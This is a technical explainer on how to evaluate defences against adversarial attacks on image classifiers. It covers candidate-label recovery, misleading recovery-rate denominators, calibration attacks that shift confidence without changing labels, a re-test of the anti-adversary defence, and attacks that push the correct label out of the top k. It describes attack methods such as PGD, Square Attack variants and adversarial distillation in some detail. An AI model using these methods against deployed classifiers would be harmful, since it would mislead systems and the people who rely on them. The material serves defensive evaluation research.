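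Reordering the top-k predictions can raise accuracy by at most the gap between the base classifier's top-k and top-1 accuracy under the same attack. If these are 80% and 70%, even perfect reordering would add only ten points. The correct label is in the top k for only a third of the 30% of images that the base classifier gets wrong. The 80% figure looks high mostly because it includes the images on which the attack failed.

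An experiment with the distance-based defence CODIP shows how the two quantities can trade off. In *Supplementary Material for Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*, Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2025) varied the number of candidates for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The row for k = 1 gives the base classifier's accuracy from their main paper, because a defence with one candidate can only return the base classifier's prediction. The attacks targeted the base classifier.

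| Candidates (k) | Clean | L-infinity attack, 8/255 | L2 attack, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.33% | 60.77% | 35.01% |
| 2 | 86.37% | 66.45% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 85.79% | 67.12% | 53.30% |
| 7 | 85.63% | 67.12% | 53.55% |
| 9 | 85.21% | 66.97% | 53.31% |
| 10 (all labels) | 84.86% | 66.96% | 53.32% |

When all ten labels are candidates, recall is always 100%, so ranking accuracy under the L-infinity attack is 66.96%. With two candidates, recall must be at least 66.45%, because final accuracy can't exceed it, but the table doesn't determine its exact value. If recall were 75%, ranking accuracy would be about 89%.

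Increasing the number of candidates from two to ten removes every failure caused by a missing label, but accuracy under the L-infinity attack rises by only half a point. Either few correct labels were missing at k = 2, or the larger set introduced almost as many ranking mistakes as the omissions it prevented. Measuring candidate recall at k = 2 would show which explanation is right. Accuracy on clean images falls steadily as k grows, because each extra label gives the defence another chance to override a correct prediction.

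A defence can restore a label to the top five predictions far more often than it restores it to first place. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), masking parts of attacked images brought the label predicted before the attack into the top five every time, but into first place only 40.64% of the time.

### Chance levels

*Loss Functions for Top-k Error* (2015) shows that the best top-k accuracy any classifier could achieve on an image is the sum of the k largest label probabilities, given that image. If the image carried no information about the label and all C labels were equally common, each probability would be 1/C and the sum would be k/C. A random list of five labels therefore contains the correct one 50% of the time with 10 classes and 0.5% with 1,000.

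Chance levels change once an attack has succeeded. The top-ranked label is then wrong, so k − 1 places in the list remain for the other C − 1 labels. A defence that excludes the top-ranked label and picks another at random is right with probability 1/(C − 1).

| Classes | Random top-5 list contains the correct label | Same, if the first label is wrong | Random replacement for a wrong label is correct |
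|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 5% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

With two classes, changing a wrong label always recovers the right one. A 100% recovery rate on a two-class task is therefore no evidence that the recovery method works, and the only difficulty is detecting which labels are wrong.

A top-5 accuracy of 80% is a much weaker result on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. One way to compare them is to measure how much of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy each closes, (A − k/C) / (1 − k/C), where A is the top-k accuracy and C is the number of labels. This gives 60% for CIFAR-10 and 79.9% for ImageNet. This adjustment assumes that all labels are equally common. If some are much more common than others, a fixed list of the k most common labels is a better baseline than a random list.

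### How the denominator changes the result

A recovery rate describes only the images on which an attack succeeded. A working system also receives clean images, attacked images it still classifies correctly, and images it would have misclassified anyway.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and the base classifier gets 900 right before the attack. An attacker changes the predicted label of 600 of those and fails on the other 300. The defence consists of a detector and a recovery step that replaces the predicted label of every image it receives.

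- The detector catches 90% of the 600 successful attacks, or 540 images. The recovery step returns the correct label for 95% of these, or 513 images.
- The detector also flags 5% of the 300 survivors, or 15 images. The recovery step replaces their correct labels with wrong ones, which leaves 285 right.
- The 100 images that the base classifier originally got wrong stay wrong.

The final accuracy is (513 + 285) / 1,000 = 79.8%. The same outcome supports several other figures:

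| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate for the successful attacks that reach the recovery step | 513 / 540 | 95.0% |
| Recovery rate for all successful attacks | 513 / 600 | 85.5% |
| Accuracy on images that were right before the attack | 798 / 900 | 88.7% |
| Final accuracy on all images | 798 / 1,000 | 79.8% |
| Share of the lost accuracy that the defence restores | (79.8 − 30) / (90 − 30) | 83.0% |

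The last measure comes from *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The benchmark uses the agent's total reward instead of accuracy. A score of 0 means the defence restores nothing, 1 means it fully restores clean performance, and a negative score means it makes the attack's effect worse. Unlike a recovery rate, this measure also accounts for errors the defence causes on inputs that the model still classified correctly under attack.

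All the figures in the table are correct, but only the final accuracy is the share of attacked test images that the system labels correctly. Morimoto and colleagues report the equivalents of the 95% and 85.5% figures. In one CIFAR-10 test, the detector caught only 77.5% of the successful attacks and their method corrected about 96% of those, so it recovered 74.5% of all successful attacks.

A recovery step that always changes the label needs a detector that finds wrong labels, whether or not someone has altered the image. All 900 of the images that were classified correctly at first have been attacked, so a perfect tampering detector would flag them all, including the 300 survivors whose labels are still correct. The recovery step would then correct 570 of the 600 wrong labels but spoil all 300 correct ones, for a final accuracy of 57%.

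#### When most inputs are clean

*Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques* (2020) argues that accuracy on a mixed stream of inputs matters more than the detection rate, because real systems have no advance information about which images are clean.

The worked example shows how much the mix can matter. If the detector also flags 5% of the 900 clean images that the base classifier gets right, the defence lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 85.5%. Let q be the share of inputs that someone has attacked:

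- Without the defence, accuracy is 0.90(1 − q) + 0.30q.
- With the defence, accuracy is 0.855(1 − q) + 0.798q.

The defence causes as many mistakes as it prevents when q, the share of inputs that are attacks, is about 8.3%. Below that, it causes more than it prevents, despite its 95% recovery rate. It might still be worth using if mistakes caused by an attacker do more harm than ordinary ones.

#### How the choice of images matters

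Papers often select their test images before measuring recovery. Morimoto and colleagues used 1,000 images for each combination of dataset and attack, all of which the base classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. In the CIFAR-100 tests of *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses using a Distribution Classifier* (2019), the undefended model likewise scores 100% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. Selecting images this way isolates the effect of the defence, but the accuracies aren't comparable with those measured on a full test set, which includes images the base classifier gets wrong without an attack and others it still gets right after one.

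Selection also means that each attack has its own set of images. Suppose that attack A breaks 200 of the 900 images and the defence recovers 100 of them, while attack B breaks 600 and the defence recovers 450. If the defence leaves the survivors alone, the results are:

| Attack | Recovery rate | Images right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 700 + 100 = 800 |
| B | 75% | 300 + 450 = 750 |

The recovery rate is higher under B, although B does more damage.

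Averaging recovery rates over attacks can mislead. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends combining attacks image by image. For a recovery defence, this means counting an image as correct only if the defence returns the right label under every attack. A defence that is right on 80% of the images under each of two attacks could be right under both on anywhere from 60% to 80% of them, and readers can't tell the exact figure from a table with one row per attack.

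A conditional rate is easier to interpret next to the rate that determines its denominator. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports both. It plants images with wrong labels, called canaries, in the training data and measures how many of them the model classifies with the wrong label. It then tests, for those canaries only, whether a small perturbation restores the original label. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all canaries that the model classified with the wrong label and the perturbation restored to the original.

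### When a list of labels is useful

A top-k answer is useful if a person or another program will choose from it. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, give recommender systems, web search and image-labelling cloud services as examples. They calculated that, under any L2 perturbation smaller than 0.5, one ImageNet classifier keeps an accuracy of about 46.6% for the top label, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five. The extra 16 points help someone who can pick the right label from five suggestions, but not a program that always uses the top label.

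The chooser needs information that the classifier lacks or has misread. A person looking at a faintly altered photograph of a cat can usually see that it is a cat, so the list mainly saves them from searching through a thousand labels. A second program could use other evidence, such as a map of stop sign locations. If it uses only the same image and a similar network, the attack may mislead it too. Either way, the accuracy of the whole system is still candidate recall times how often the chooser picks the correct label when the list includes it.

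A list is not enough when the system must act on one label. A self-driving car that has narrowed a sign down to "stop" and "speed limit 45" still has to decide whether to brake. The exception is when every label on the list calls for the same action. A car that should slow down for any of three warning signs doesn't need to distinguish between them. In such cases, testers could measure how often the system takes the right action, which may be higher than its top-1 accuracy and lower than its top-k accuracy.

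### What a report should state

To interpret the results of a candidate-label defence, a reader needs its final accuracy and also:

- **The values of k and C.** These determine the chance level. If k equals C, candidate recall is 100% whatever the attack does.
- **Clean accuracy, with and without the defence.** The difference is the price of using the defence when nobody is attacking.
- **The base classifier's top-1 and top-k accuracy under the same attack.** Top-1 accuracy shows whether the defence helps at all, and top-k accuracy is the most it could achieve by reordering the list. Both must come from the same attacked images as the final accuracy, because an attack designed to lower the correct label's rank can reduce top-k accuracy much further than one that only changes the first label.
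- **How the testers selected the images, and how many there were.** If they kept only successful attacks, the report should give the number of images before selection and the attack's success rate. With 1,000 randomly chosen images, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level.

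## Attacks that change the label and attacks that only lower confidence

Robust accuracy and the recovery rate both measure how well a defence works against an attacker who wants the model to return a wrong label. Attackers can have other goals, and a defence can score well simply because the attack in the test did not change the label.

### Four goals

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists four goals for an attacker. The examples below use a classifier with three labels. Its logits for an unaltered photograph of a cat are 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "bus".

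| Goal | The attack succeeds if | Example logits (cat, dog, bus) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered photograph) | | 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 84%, 11%, 4% |
| Confidence reduction | confidence in the original label falls | 2.4, 2.2, 1.0 | 48%, 40%, 12% |
| Misclassification | the label differs from the original one | 2.2, 2.4, 1.0 | 40%, 48%, 12% |
| Targeted misclassification | an input of any kind, such as a pattern of speckles, gets the label "bus" | 1.0, 1.0, 3.9 | 5%, 5%, 90% |
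| Source/target misclassification | this particular photograph gets the label "bus" | 2.0, 1.5, 3.0 | 23%, 14%, 63% |

Most later papers use "targeted attack" for what Papernot and colleagues call source/target misclassification. Their own attack, which had this goal, made a network classify handwritten digits as any other digit the attacker chose. It had a success rate of 97.10% and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

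The definition of confidence reduction doesn't require the label to stay the same, and an attack that changes the label usually lowers confidence in the original one too. Separating the two goals takes an extra condition. In the strict sense, a confidence-reduction attack turns x into x′ such that

f(x′) = f(x) and p_c(x′) < p_c(x), where c = f(x)

In the table, the outputs for confidence reduction and misclassification are almost the same. Moving two logits by 0.2 each turns one into the other, but a label-only test scores the first image as a complete success for the defence and the second as a complete failure.

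For years, researchers focused on attacks that change the label. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, lists confidence reduction among the attacker's goals but notes that the literature had not explored it. Only some label changes may matter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

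### The goal is separate from the method

PGD raises the cross-entropy loss −log p_y(x), which is the same as lowering confidence in the correct label y. Testers still use it as a label-changing attack, and count it as successful only if the predicted label becomes wrong.

The loss alone often doesn't show whether an attack has changed the predicted label. If p_y, the model's confidence in the correct label y, is above 1/2, no other label can have a higher probability, so the prediction is still correct. If p_y is below 1/C, where C is the number of labels, some other label must have a higher probability. With ten labels, these limits correspond to losses of about 0.69 and 2.30. Between them, the outcome depends on how the remaining confidence is distributed. If the correct label has 40%, the prediction is wrong when another label has 48%, but right when two others have 30% each. An attack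 can therefore raise the average loss a great deal without causing any errors, and a PGD run that fails to change the label has in effect only lowered confidence.

"Lowering confidence" can also refer to either the correct label or the predicted label. An attack that changes the label lowers confidence in the correct label, but confidence in the new prediction may be high. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives an example in which a small perturbation makes an ImageNet network label a photograph of a Samoyed dog as an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence. Low confidence in the prediction is therefore not a reliable sign of an attack.

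Decision-based attacks such as RayS, which works with L-infinity budgets, have the same goal as PGD but cannot measure whether confidence has fallen, so a defence that changes only the scores does not hinder them.

### Moving confidence while the label stays fixed

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the images it labels with 80% confidence, it should get about 80% right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

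ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over the bins b

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. If a model labels every image correctly but with only 48% confidence, its ECE is 0.52.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack that changes a model's confidence without changing any of its predictions. It moves correctly classified images towards the decision boundary and misclassified ones away from it. The model can then be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which harms any system that acts only on the most confident predictions.

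Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied this kind of attack more broadly. They tested four versions:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the predicted label's confidence and the next highest.
- The overconfidence attack pushes confidence in the predicted label towards 100%.
- The maximum miscalibration attack makes the model underconfident where it is right and overconfident where it is wrong, so the attacker needs to know the correct labels.
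- The random confidence attack picks a random confidence for each image and moves the model towards it.

The main experiments adapt Square Attack, the random search that AutoAttack also uses. At each step, the attack tries a random change to the image and keeps it only if the objective improves and the predicted label stays the same. The adapted version also omits the large perturbation that Square Attack normally starts with, because that perturbation tends to change the label.

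Gradients were harder to use because ordinary PGD steps crossed the decision boundary so often that an attack that rejected all of those steps made little progress. Obadinma and colleagues instead discarded a random part of each update, with a dropout rate of 0.95 when lowering confidence and 0.2 when raising it. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes the same difficulty in networks that classify graph data, where even minimal gradient-based changes often alter the label.

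The table shows results for the Square Attack version for a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-100. Each attack could change pixel values by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255, and ran for at most 1,000 iterations on each of 500 images. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 91.6% | 0.052 | |
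| Underconfidence | 88.1% | 46.5% | 0.540 | 74 |
| Overconfidence | 88.1% | 99.6% | 0.124 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 88.1% | 50.2% | 0.606 | 73 |
| Random confidence | 88.1% | 51.4% | 0.558 | 69 |

The underconfidence attack halved the model's confidence without causing any errors. It also lowered average confidence from 98.0% to 59.1% on a network that classifies German traffic signs, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

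Obadinma and colleagues also derived the highest ECE that a maximum miscalibration attack could reach. If a model with C labels has accuracy q, the worst case is 100% confidence in every wrong answer and 1/C in every right one, since the top label can't fall below 1/C. The ECE is then

q(1 − 1/C) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/C

which is about 0.99 for this network. They attribute the much lower measured value to the limit on iterations, but the objective probably contributes too. The search on a correctly classified image stops once the top two labels are nearly tied, and two tied labels can have almost 50% each. Reaching 1/C would take a tie among all 100 labels.

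#### Detecting and resisting these attacks

Detectors designed for ordinary adversarial examples often do worse on calibration attacks. On CIFAR-100, for example, SpectralDefense detected the original Square Attack with 98.0% accuracy and the underconfidence version with 65.5%. The drop was smaller in some other tests, such as on traffic signs, where its accuracy fell from 98.5% for ordinary PGD to 93.0% for its underconfidence version.

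Defences against label changes protect only partly against attacks on confidence. Adversarial training reduced the CIFAR-100 network's ECE under maximum miscalibration from 0.606 to 0.431, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about nine percentage points. Training on calibration attacks instead lowered accuracy by only about four points, but reduced the ECE only to 0.504. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all logits by a constant, worked well on clean images but left an ECE of 0.643 under attack.

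The best result on this network, 0.218, came from a method that Obadinma and colleagues call compression scaling, which maps low confidences to higher ones. It assumes that the classifier is usually right, so a low confidence is more likely to be caused by an attack than by a mistake. Raising low confidences improves the average but makes the confidences less useful for finding the images the model got wrong.

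Later studies have looked at both training and guarantees. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* generates images that a model classifies correctly but with limited confidence, and reports that training on them protects against such attacks. *CalCErt* (2026) estimates how quickly a medical image classifier's confidence can change near each input, and uses this to bound the worst-case change within an L2 budget. It reports usable bounds across 220 combinations of task, perturbation and network, but the bounds may not hold if the estimated rate is too low.

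### What each goal does to a recovery test

If an attack leaves an image's predicted label unchanged, a defence can return the correct label by doing nothing. Counting such images as recoveries inflates the result.

Suppose the base classifier gets 900 images right, and an attack lowers confidence on all of them but changes the label of only 600. The defence corrects 300 of those 600 and leaves the other 300 images alone:

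| Images counted | Defence | No defence |
|---|---|---|
| 600 with a changed label | 300 / 600 = 50% | 0 / 600 = 0% |
| All 900 that the attack altered | 600 / 900 = 66.7% | 300 / 900 = 33.3% |

The successes in the second row include 300 images that the defence did not need to correct. A strict confidence-reduction attack would change no labels, so the recovery rate would be undefined, and a defence that did nothing would return the correct label for all 900 images.

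When an attack lowers confidence but leaves the label correct, a recovery method that always replaces the label, such as Morimoto and colleagues' re-attack, would make the label wrong on any image that its detector flagged.

#### When altered scores mislead the defence

A confidence-reduction attack on the base classifier can also change the label that a candidate-label defence returns. For example, a defence might push the cat photograph from the first table towards each candidate label and rank the candidates by the confidence they reach. Suppose each push raises only its own label's logit, by 1 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "bus".

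| Photograph | Base classifier's label | "Cat" after its push | "Dog" after its push | "Bus" after its push | Defence returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | cat | 94% | 49% | 11% | cat |
| With reduced confidence | cat | 72% | 83% | 27% | dog |

The attack did not change the base classifier's label, but only removed the lead that had kept "cat" ahead of a label with a steeper gradient. This lowered the base classifier's confidence but made the defended system misclassify the input. A report that describes an attack as preserving the label should therefore state which system's label stays the same.

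#### Measuring the damage to confidence

An attack can sharply lower a model's confidence without changing its top-1 accuracy, top-k accuracy or candidate recall. This matters if another part of the system uses the confidence. Suppose a clinic sends every scan with a confidence below 60% to a specialist. An underconfidence attack could send the specialist hundreds of scans that the model had classified correctly, and an overconfidence attack on misclassified scans could keep them from being reviewed.

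ECE can miss this second kind of damage. On Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects, the overconfidence attack raised a ResNet-50's average confidence from 93.6% to 99.2% and lowered its ECE from 0.035 to 0.028. The network was right 96.6% of the time and had been slightly underconfident, so the attack brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy, even though it also raised the network's confidence in its wrong answers.

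*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a similar effect in language models that state their confidence in words. When attacks lowered confidence, GPT-4's ECE increased in most cases, but Llama-3 70B's could appear to fall, probably because that model was already overconfident.

A test of confidence attacks therefore needs to report ECE and the change in confidence on individual images, averaged separately for images the model had classified correctly and incorrectly. It should also report the share of images whose label stayed the same, because results that mix confidence reductions with label changes are hard to interpret. Robust accuracy is still needed alongside these figures, because a defence may restore confidence without correcting any labels, as the next example shows.

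### The anti-adversary defence

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a defence that perturbs each input to make the model more confident in the label it already predicts. Their reasoning was that attacks work by lowering confidence in the correct label, so a push in the opposite direction should counter them. The method needs no training and has three steps:

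1. The base classifier predicts a label ŷ for the input x.
2. Starting from γ = 0, the defence takes K steps of the form γ ← γ − α · sign(∇L(x + γ, ŷ)), where L is the cross-entropy loss. Each step raises the model's confidence in ŷ.
3. The base classifier labels x + γ, and the defence returns the result.

The usual settings were K = 2 steps of size α = 0.15. Together, the steps can change a pixel value by up to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the attacker's budget of 8/255. In candidate-label terms, this defence has a single candidate.

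#### The theoretical argument

Alfarra and colleagues analysed SimBA, a score-based attack that tries small steps in random directions and keeps those that raise the loss. If the attacker takes a step of length ε and the defence responds with a step of length (1 − c)ε in the opposite direction, the image moves by only cε. If c is 0.5, half of each step is lost, and the attacker needs more queries to raise the loss by the same amount. If c is 0 or less, the attack makes no progress.

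This result holds only if the defence moves along the direction the attacker chose and the model's current prediction is correct. Once an image has crossed the decision boundary, the defence raises confidence in the wrong label. The theorem also concerns how fast one attack can raise the loss. Robust accuracy depends on whether any perturbation within the budget changes the label, which the theorem does not establish.

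#### The reported gains and the re-test

The defence appeared to work well when Alfarra and colleagues added it to five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about 19 percentage points on average. The strongest result was for a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the model's weights. Croce and colleagues later retested the defence on an AWP network as part of a wider study of defences that run an optimisation on each input.

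| Attack on the AWP network, budget 8/255 | Without the defence | With the defence | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.25% | 88.25% | Alfarra and colleagues |
| AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy | 63.81% | 80.65% | Alfarra and colleagues |
| FAB | 60.98% | 87.06% | Alfarra and colleagues |
| Full AutoAttack | 60.53% | 79.21% | Alfarra and colleagues |
| RayS, 10,000 queries | 66.6% | 66.6% | Croce and colleagues |
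| PGD computed on the base classifier | 63.7% | 63.7% | Croce and colleagues |

Accuracy under the RayS attack was the same with and without the defence because the defence makes the classifier more confident in its predictions but leaves those predictions essentially unchanged. If the defended system returns the same label as the base classifier for every possible input, the two have the same adversarial examples and the same robust accuracy.

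In practice, the match is not quite perfect. Croce and colleagues observed that numerical inaccuracies change a decision in rare cases, and that this effect disappears with smaller defensive steps. It also appears in Alfarra and colleagues' results, where clean accuracy fell by up to 0.95 points for a few networks, which could not happen if every label stayed the same.

The defence does change the scores. According to Croce and colleagues, it makes the model highly confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and causes numerical problems for PGD and for score-based attacks such as Square Attack. The adversarial examples still exist, but they are harder to find with these attacks. This can make a model look much more robust than it is. For a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, Alfarra and colleagues measured an accuracy of 4.8% without the defence and 72.7% with it under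 NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores.

#### What the original paper acknowledged

Alfarra and colleagues recognised that the defence depends on the base classifier's prediction, so an attacker who knows how it works can compute an adversarial example on the base classifier alone. They state that any example that fools the base classifier also fools the defended one, and they conclude that the base classifier's robust accuracy is a lower bound on that of the defended system.

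If, as the premise holds, every example that fools the base classifier also fools the defended system, the defended system can't be more robust than the base classifier. AutoAttack had already reduced the AWP network's accuracy to 60.53%, so transferring the same examples should reduce the defended system's accuracy to about 60.53% as well. The reported 79.21% therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at least 18 points, and the original paper contained enough information to show this.

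They replied that such an attacker is unrealistic because companies that offer a model online usually keep its weights secret, and that resisting attackers who see only the outputs is valuable in itself. That is a reasonable point about deployment, but RayS doesn't need the weights either. It uses only the predicted label, which is less information than the score-based attacks that the defence resists require, and any service that returns scores also reveals the label. The defence can still slow down an attacker who relies on scores, but only until they switch to a decision-based attack.

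Alfarra and colleagues ran two decision-based attacks on 100 images. Under the Boundary Attack, accuracy was 86.0% with or without the defence. Under the QEBA attack, the defence raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.0%, a difference of one image. Croce and colleagues point out that 86.0% is suspiciously close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%, and suggest that the attack was set up incorrectly or stopped too early. Because the attacks barely affected the undefended network, these results provide little evidence about the defence.

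#### Similar defences

Other defences that change scores without changing predictions have the same weakness. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested one called AAA on CIFAR-10. AAA misled score-based attacks but was ineffective against decision-based ones. RayS, which uses only labels, was more effective than the score-based attacks in these tests. AAA may still be useful for protecting confidence, since it was among the better defences in Obadinma and colleagues' tests of calibration attacks.

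*Robust Feature Inference* (2023) found no benefit from the anti-adversary defence on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD was 61.82% without it and 61.81% with it, and accuracy under the full AutoAttack fell slightly. The defence also made each prediction take eight times as long.

A recovery test would have exposed the problem. If a label-change attack succeeds on the base classifier, the anti-adversary defence starts from the wrong label and reinforces it, so its recovery rate should be close to zero. Comparing the two systems' labels on the same attacked images would also show this, without a new attack.

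A defence that uses the predicted label can improve on the base classifier only if it obtains that label more reliably. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, switch off the internal units that matter least for the predicted label and classify the image again. An attack transferred from the base classifier would make this label wrong and cancel the benefit, so they add random noise to several copies of the image and average the logits before choosing the label. Their average gain under attacks designed for the defence was about 1.5 percentage points.

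## Attacks that push the correct label out of the top k

Some attacks stop as soon as the model's top prediction is wrong. The correct label then often ranks just below the wrong one, which makes it easy to recover. Other attacks continue past that point and lower the correct label's rank further, and a few are designed to push it out of the top k.

### Where ordinary attacks leave the correct label

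Zhang and Wu's *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* (2020) measured the correct label's rank after five ordinary attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without adversarial training. The Carlini–Wagner attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, and the others were untargeted.

| Attack | Success rate | Correct label in top 3 | In top 5 | In top 10 | In top 100 | Average rank |
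|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 71.9% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 30 iterations | 99.9% | 36.9% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 95.1% | 20.4 |
| FGSM | 80.7% | 25.5% | 37.8% | 52.8% | 89.2% | 44.2 |
| PGD, 10 iterations | 100% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 12.0% | 43.9% | 306.5 |
| MI-FGSM (repeated FGSM with momentum), 10 iterations | 99.9% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 32.3% | 404.4 |

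The average of 2.6 seems to count the top label as rank 0. The attack always succeeded, so the correct label was never first, and the other figures in that row imply an average of at least 3 if ranks start at 1. The average would then be 3.6.

The longer Carlini–Wagner run demoted the correct label less than the shorter one. Both runs tried nine weights for the trade-off between a small perturbation and a successful attack. The shorter run used 30 iterations per weight and the longer one used 1,000. Once the target label ranks first, the loss term for a successful attack is zero regardless of the correct label's rank, so the attack can only improve by shrinking the perturbation. More iterations therefore find a smaller perturbation, which leaves the input closer to the decision boundary.

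PGD and MI-FGSM keep lowering confidence in the correct label and do not minimise the perturbation. In Zhang and Wu's targeted tests on the same network, the average L2 length was 14.2 for PGD and 0.52 for the longer Carlini–Wagner run.

The top-10 column gives the candidate recall of a defence that keeps the base classifier's top ten labels. Even if it ranked those labels perfectly, such a defence could recover at most 12.0% of the images attacked with PGD, compared with 96.1% for the longer Carlini–Wagner run. The recovery rate therefore depends heavily on the attack, even when both attacks have a 100% success rate.

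### Fooling rate at rank K

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, proposed a measure of how far an attack demotes a label. The fooling rate at rank K is the share of attacked images whose original label is no longer among the top K:

FR@K = P(f(x) ∉ T_K(x′))

FR@1 is the ordinary success rate. If the classifier labelled every image correctly before the attack, FR@K is 100% minus its top-K accuracy under attack.

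Mopuri and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks on 10,000 correctly classified images. Most of the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, but DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have no such limit. The researchers plotted FR@K for K from 1 to 100 and calculated the area under each curve. A larger area means the attack pushes the original label further down the ranking.

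| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Repeated FGSM towards the least likely label | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GD-UAP, one perturbation for all images, made without training images | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| UAP, one perturbation for all images | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
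| Carlini–Wagner | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

PGD demoted the original label most on every network. DeepFool did not push it below third place on any of the 10,000 images, and almost always swapped the first and second labels.

DeepFool stops just past the nearest boundary, which is usually the boundary with the label that was already ranked second. If the boundaries are flat, the original label drops only to second place, because every other boundary is at least as far away.

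A simple defence against DeepFool would therefore be to return the model's second-ranked label whenever a detector flags an image. This would recover the original label almost every time, without perturbing anything. A recovery method tested on DeepFool images needs to beat this rule to show that its extra computation helps.

The low score for Carlini–Wagner depends partly on its settings. Mopuri and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made the attack demote the correct label further, but rates above 0.1 visibly distorted the images.

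An attack with a larger area under the curve can also do less damage to a particular defence. Suppose attack A always moves the correct label to rank 21, while attack B moves it beyond rank 100 on half the images and fails on the rest. If every rank from 1 to 100 counts equally, A has an area of 0.2 and B has an area of 0.5. But for a defence with 20 candidates, the relevant measure is FR@20, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. A reduces candidate recall to zero, while B only halves it.

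### Attacks designed for the top k

#### Ordered attacks and adversarial distillation

In Zhang and Wu's ordered top-k attack, the attacker chooses k wrong labels and the order in which they must fill the first k places. This is harder than defeating a candidate-label defence, which only requires any k wrong labels to outrank the correct one.

One of the two methods tried extends the Carlini–Wagner loss with a penalty for each place that does not yet match the target order of the top k labels. The loss is zero once the whole order is right, so the correct label can still be in place k + 1.

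The second, adversarial distillation, specifies a confidence for every label:

1. It gives the i-th target label a logit of 10 − 0.3(i − 1). Every other label, including the correct one, gets a logit of at most about 1, which is higher if its name is similar in meaning to the names of the targets.
2. It applies softmax to these logits to get a target distribution P*.
3. It searches for a perturbation δ that minimises ‖δ‖₂ + λ · KL(p(x + δ) ‖ P*), and tries nine values of the weight λ.

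For k = 5, the targets' confidences in P* are about 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%, which leaves only a few per cent for the other 995 labels together. The Kullback–Leibler term compares the two distributions over all the labels, so it penalises confidence that remains in the correct label even if the five targets already rank highest, in the right order.

The table shows results for ResNet-50 with randomly chosen targets and 1,000 iterations for each value of λ. Zhang and Wu used 1,000 images that all three of their test networks classified correctly.

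| k | Extended Carlini–Wagner: success | L2 size | Distillation: success | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.52 | 100% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.16 | 100% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 64.5% | 5.99 | 98.4% | 3.45 |

Increasing the number of targets from one to ten made the distillation attack's perturbation about seven times as large. With only 30 iterations, its success rate fell to 80.7% for k = 5 and 0.2% for k = 10. Both methods largely failed for k of 20 or more. Distillation's advantage at k = 10 also varied by network. On AOGNet, both methods succeeded on more than 99.8% of images, although distillation still needed smaller perturbations.

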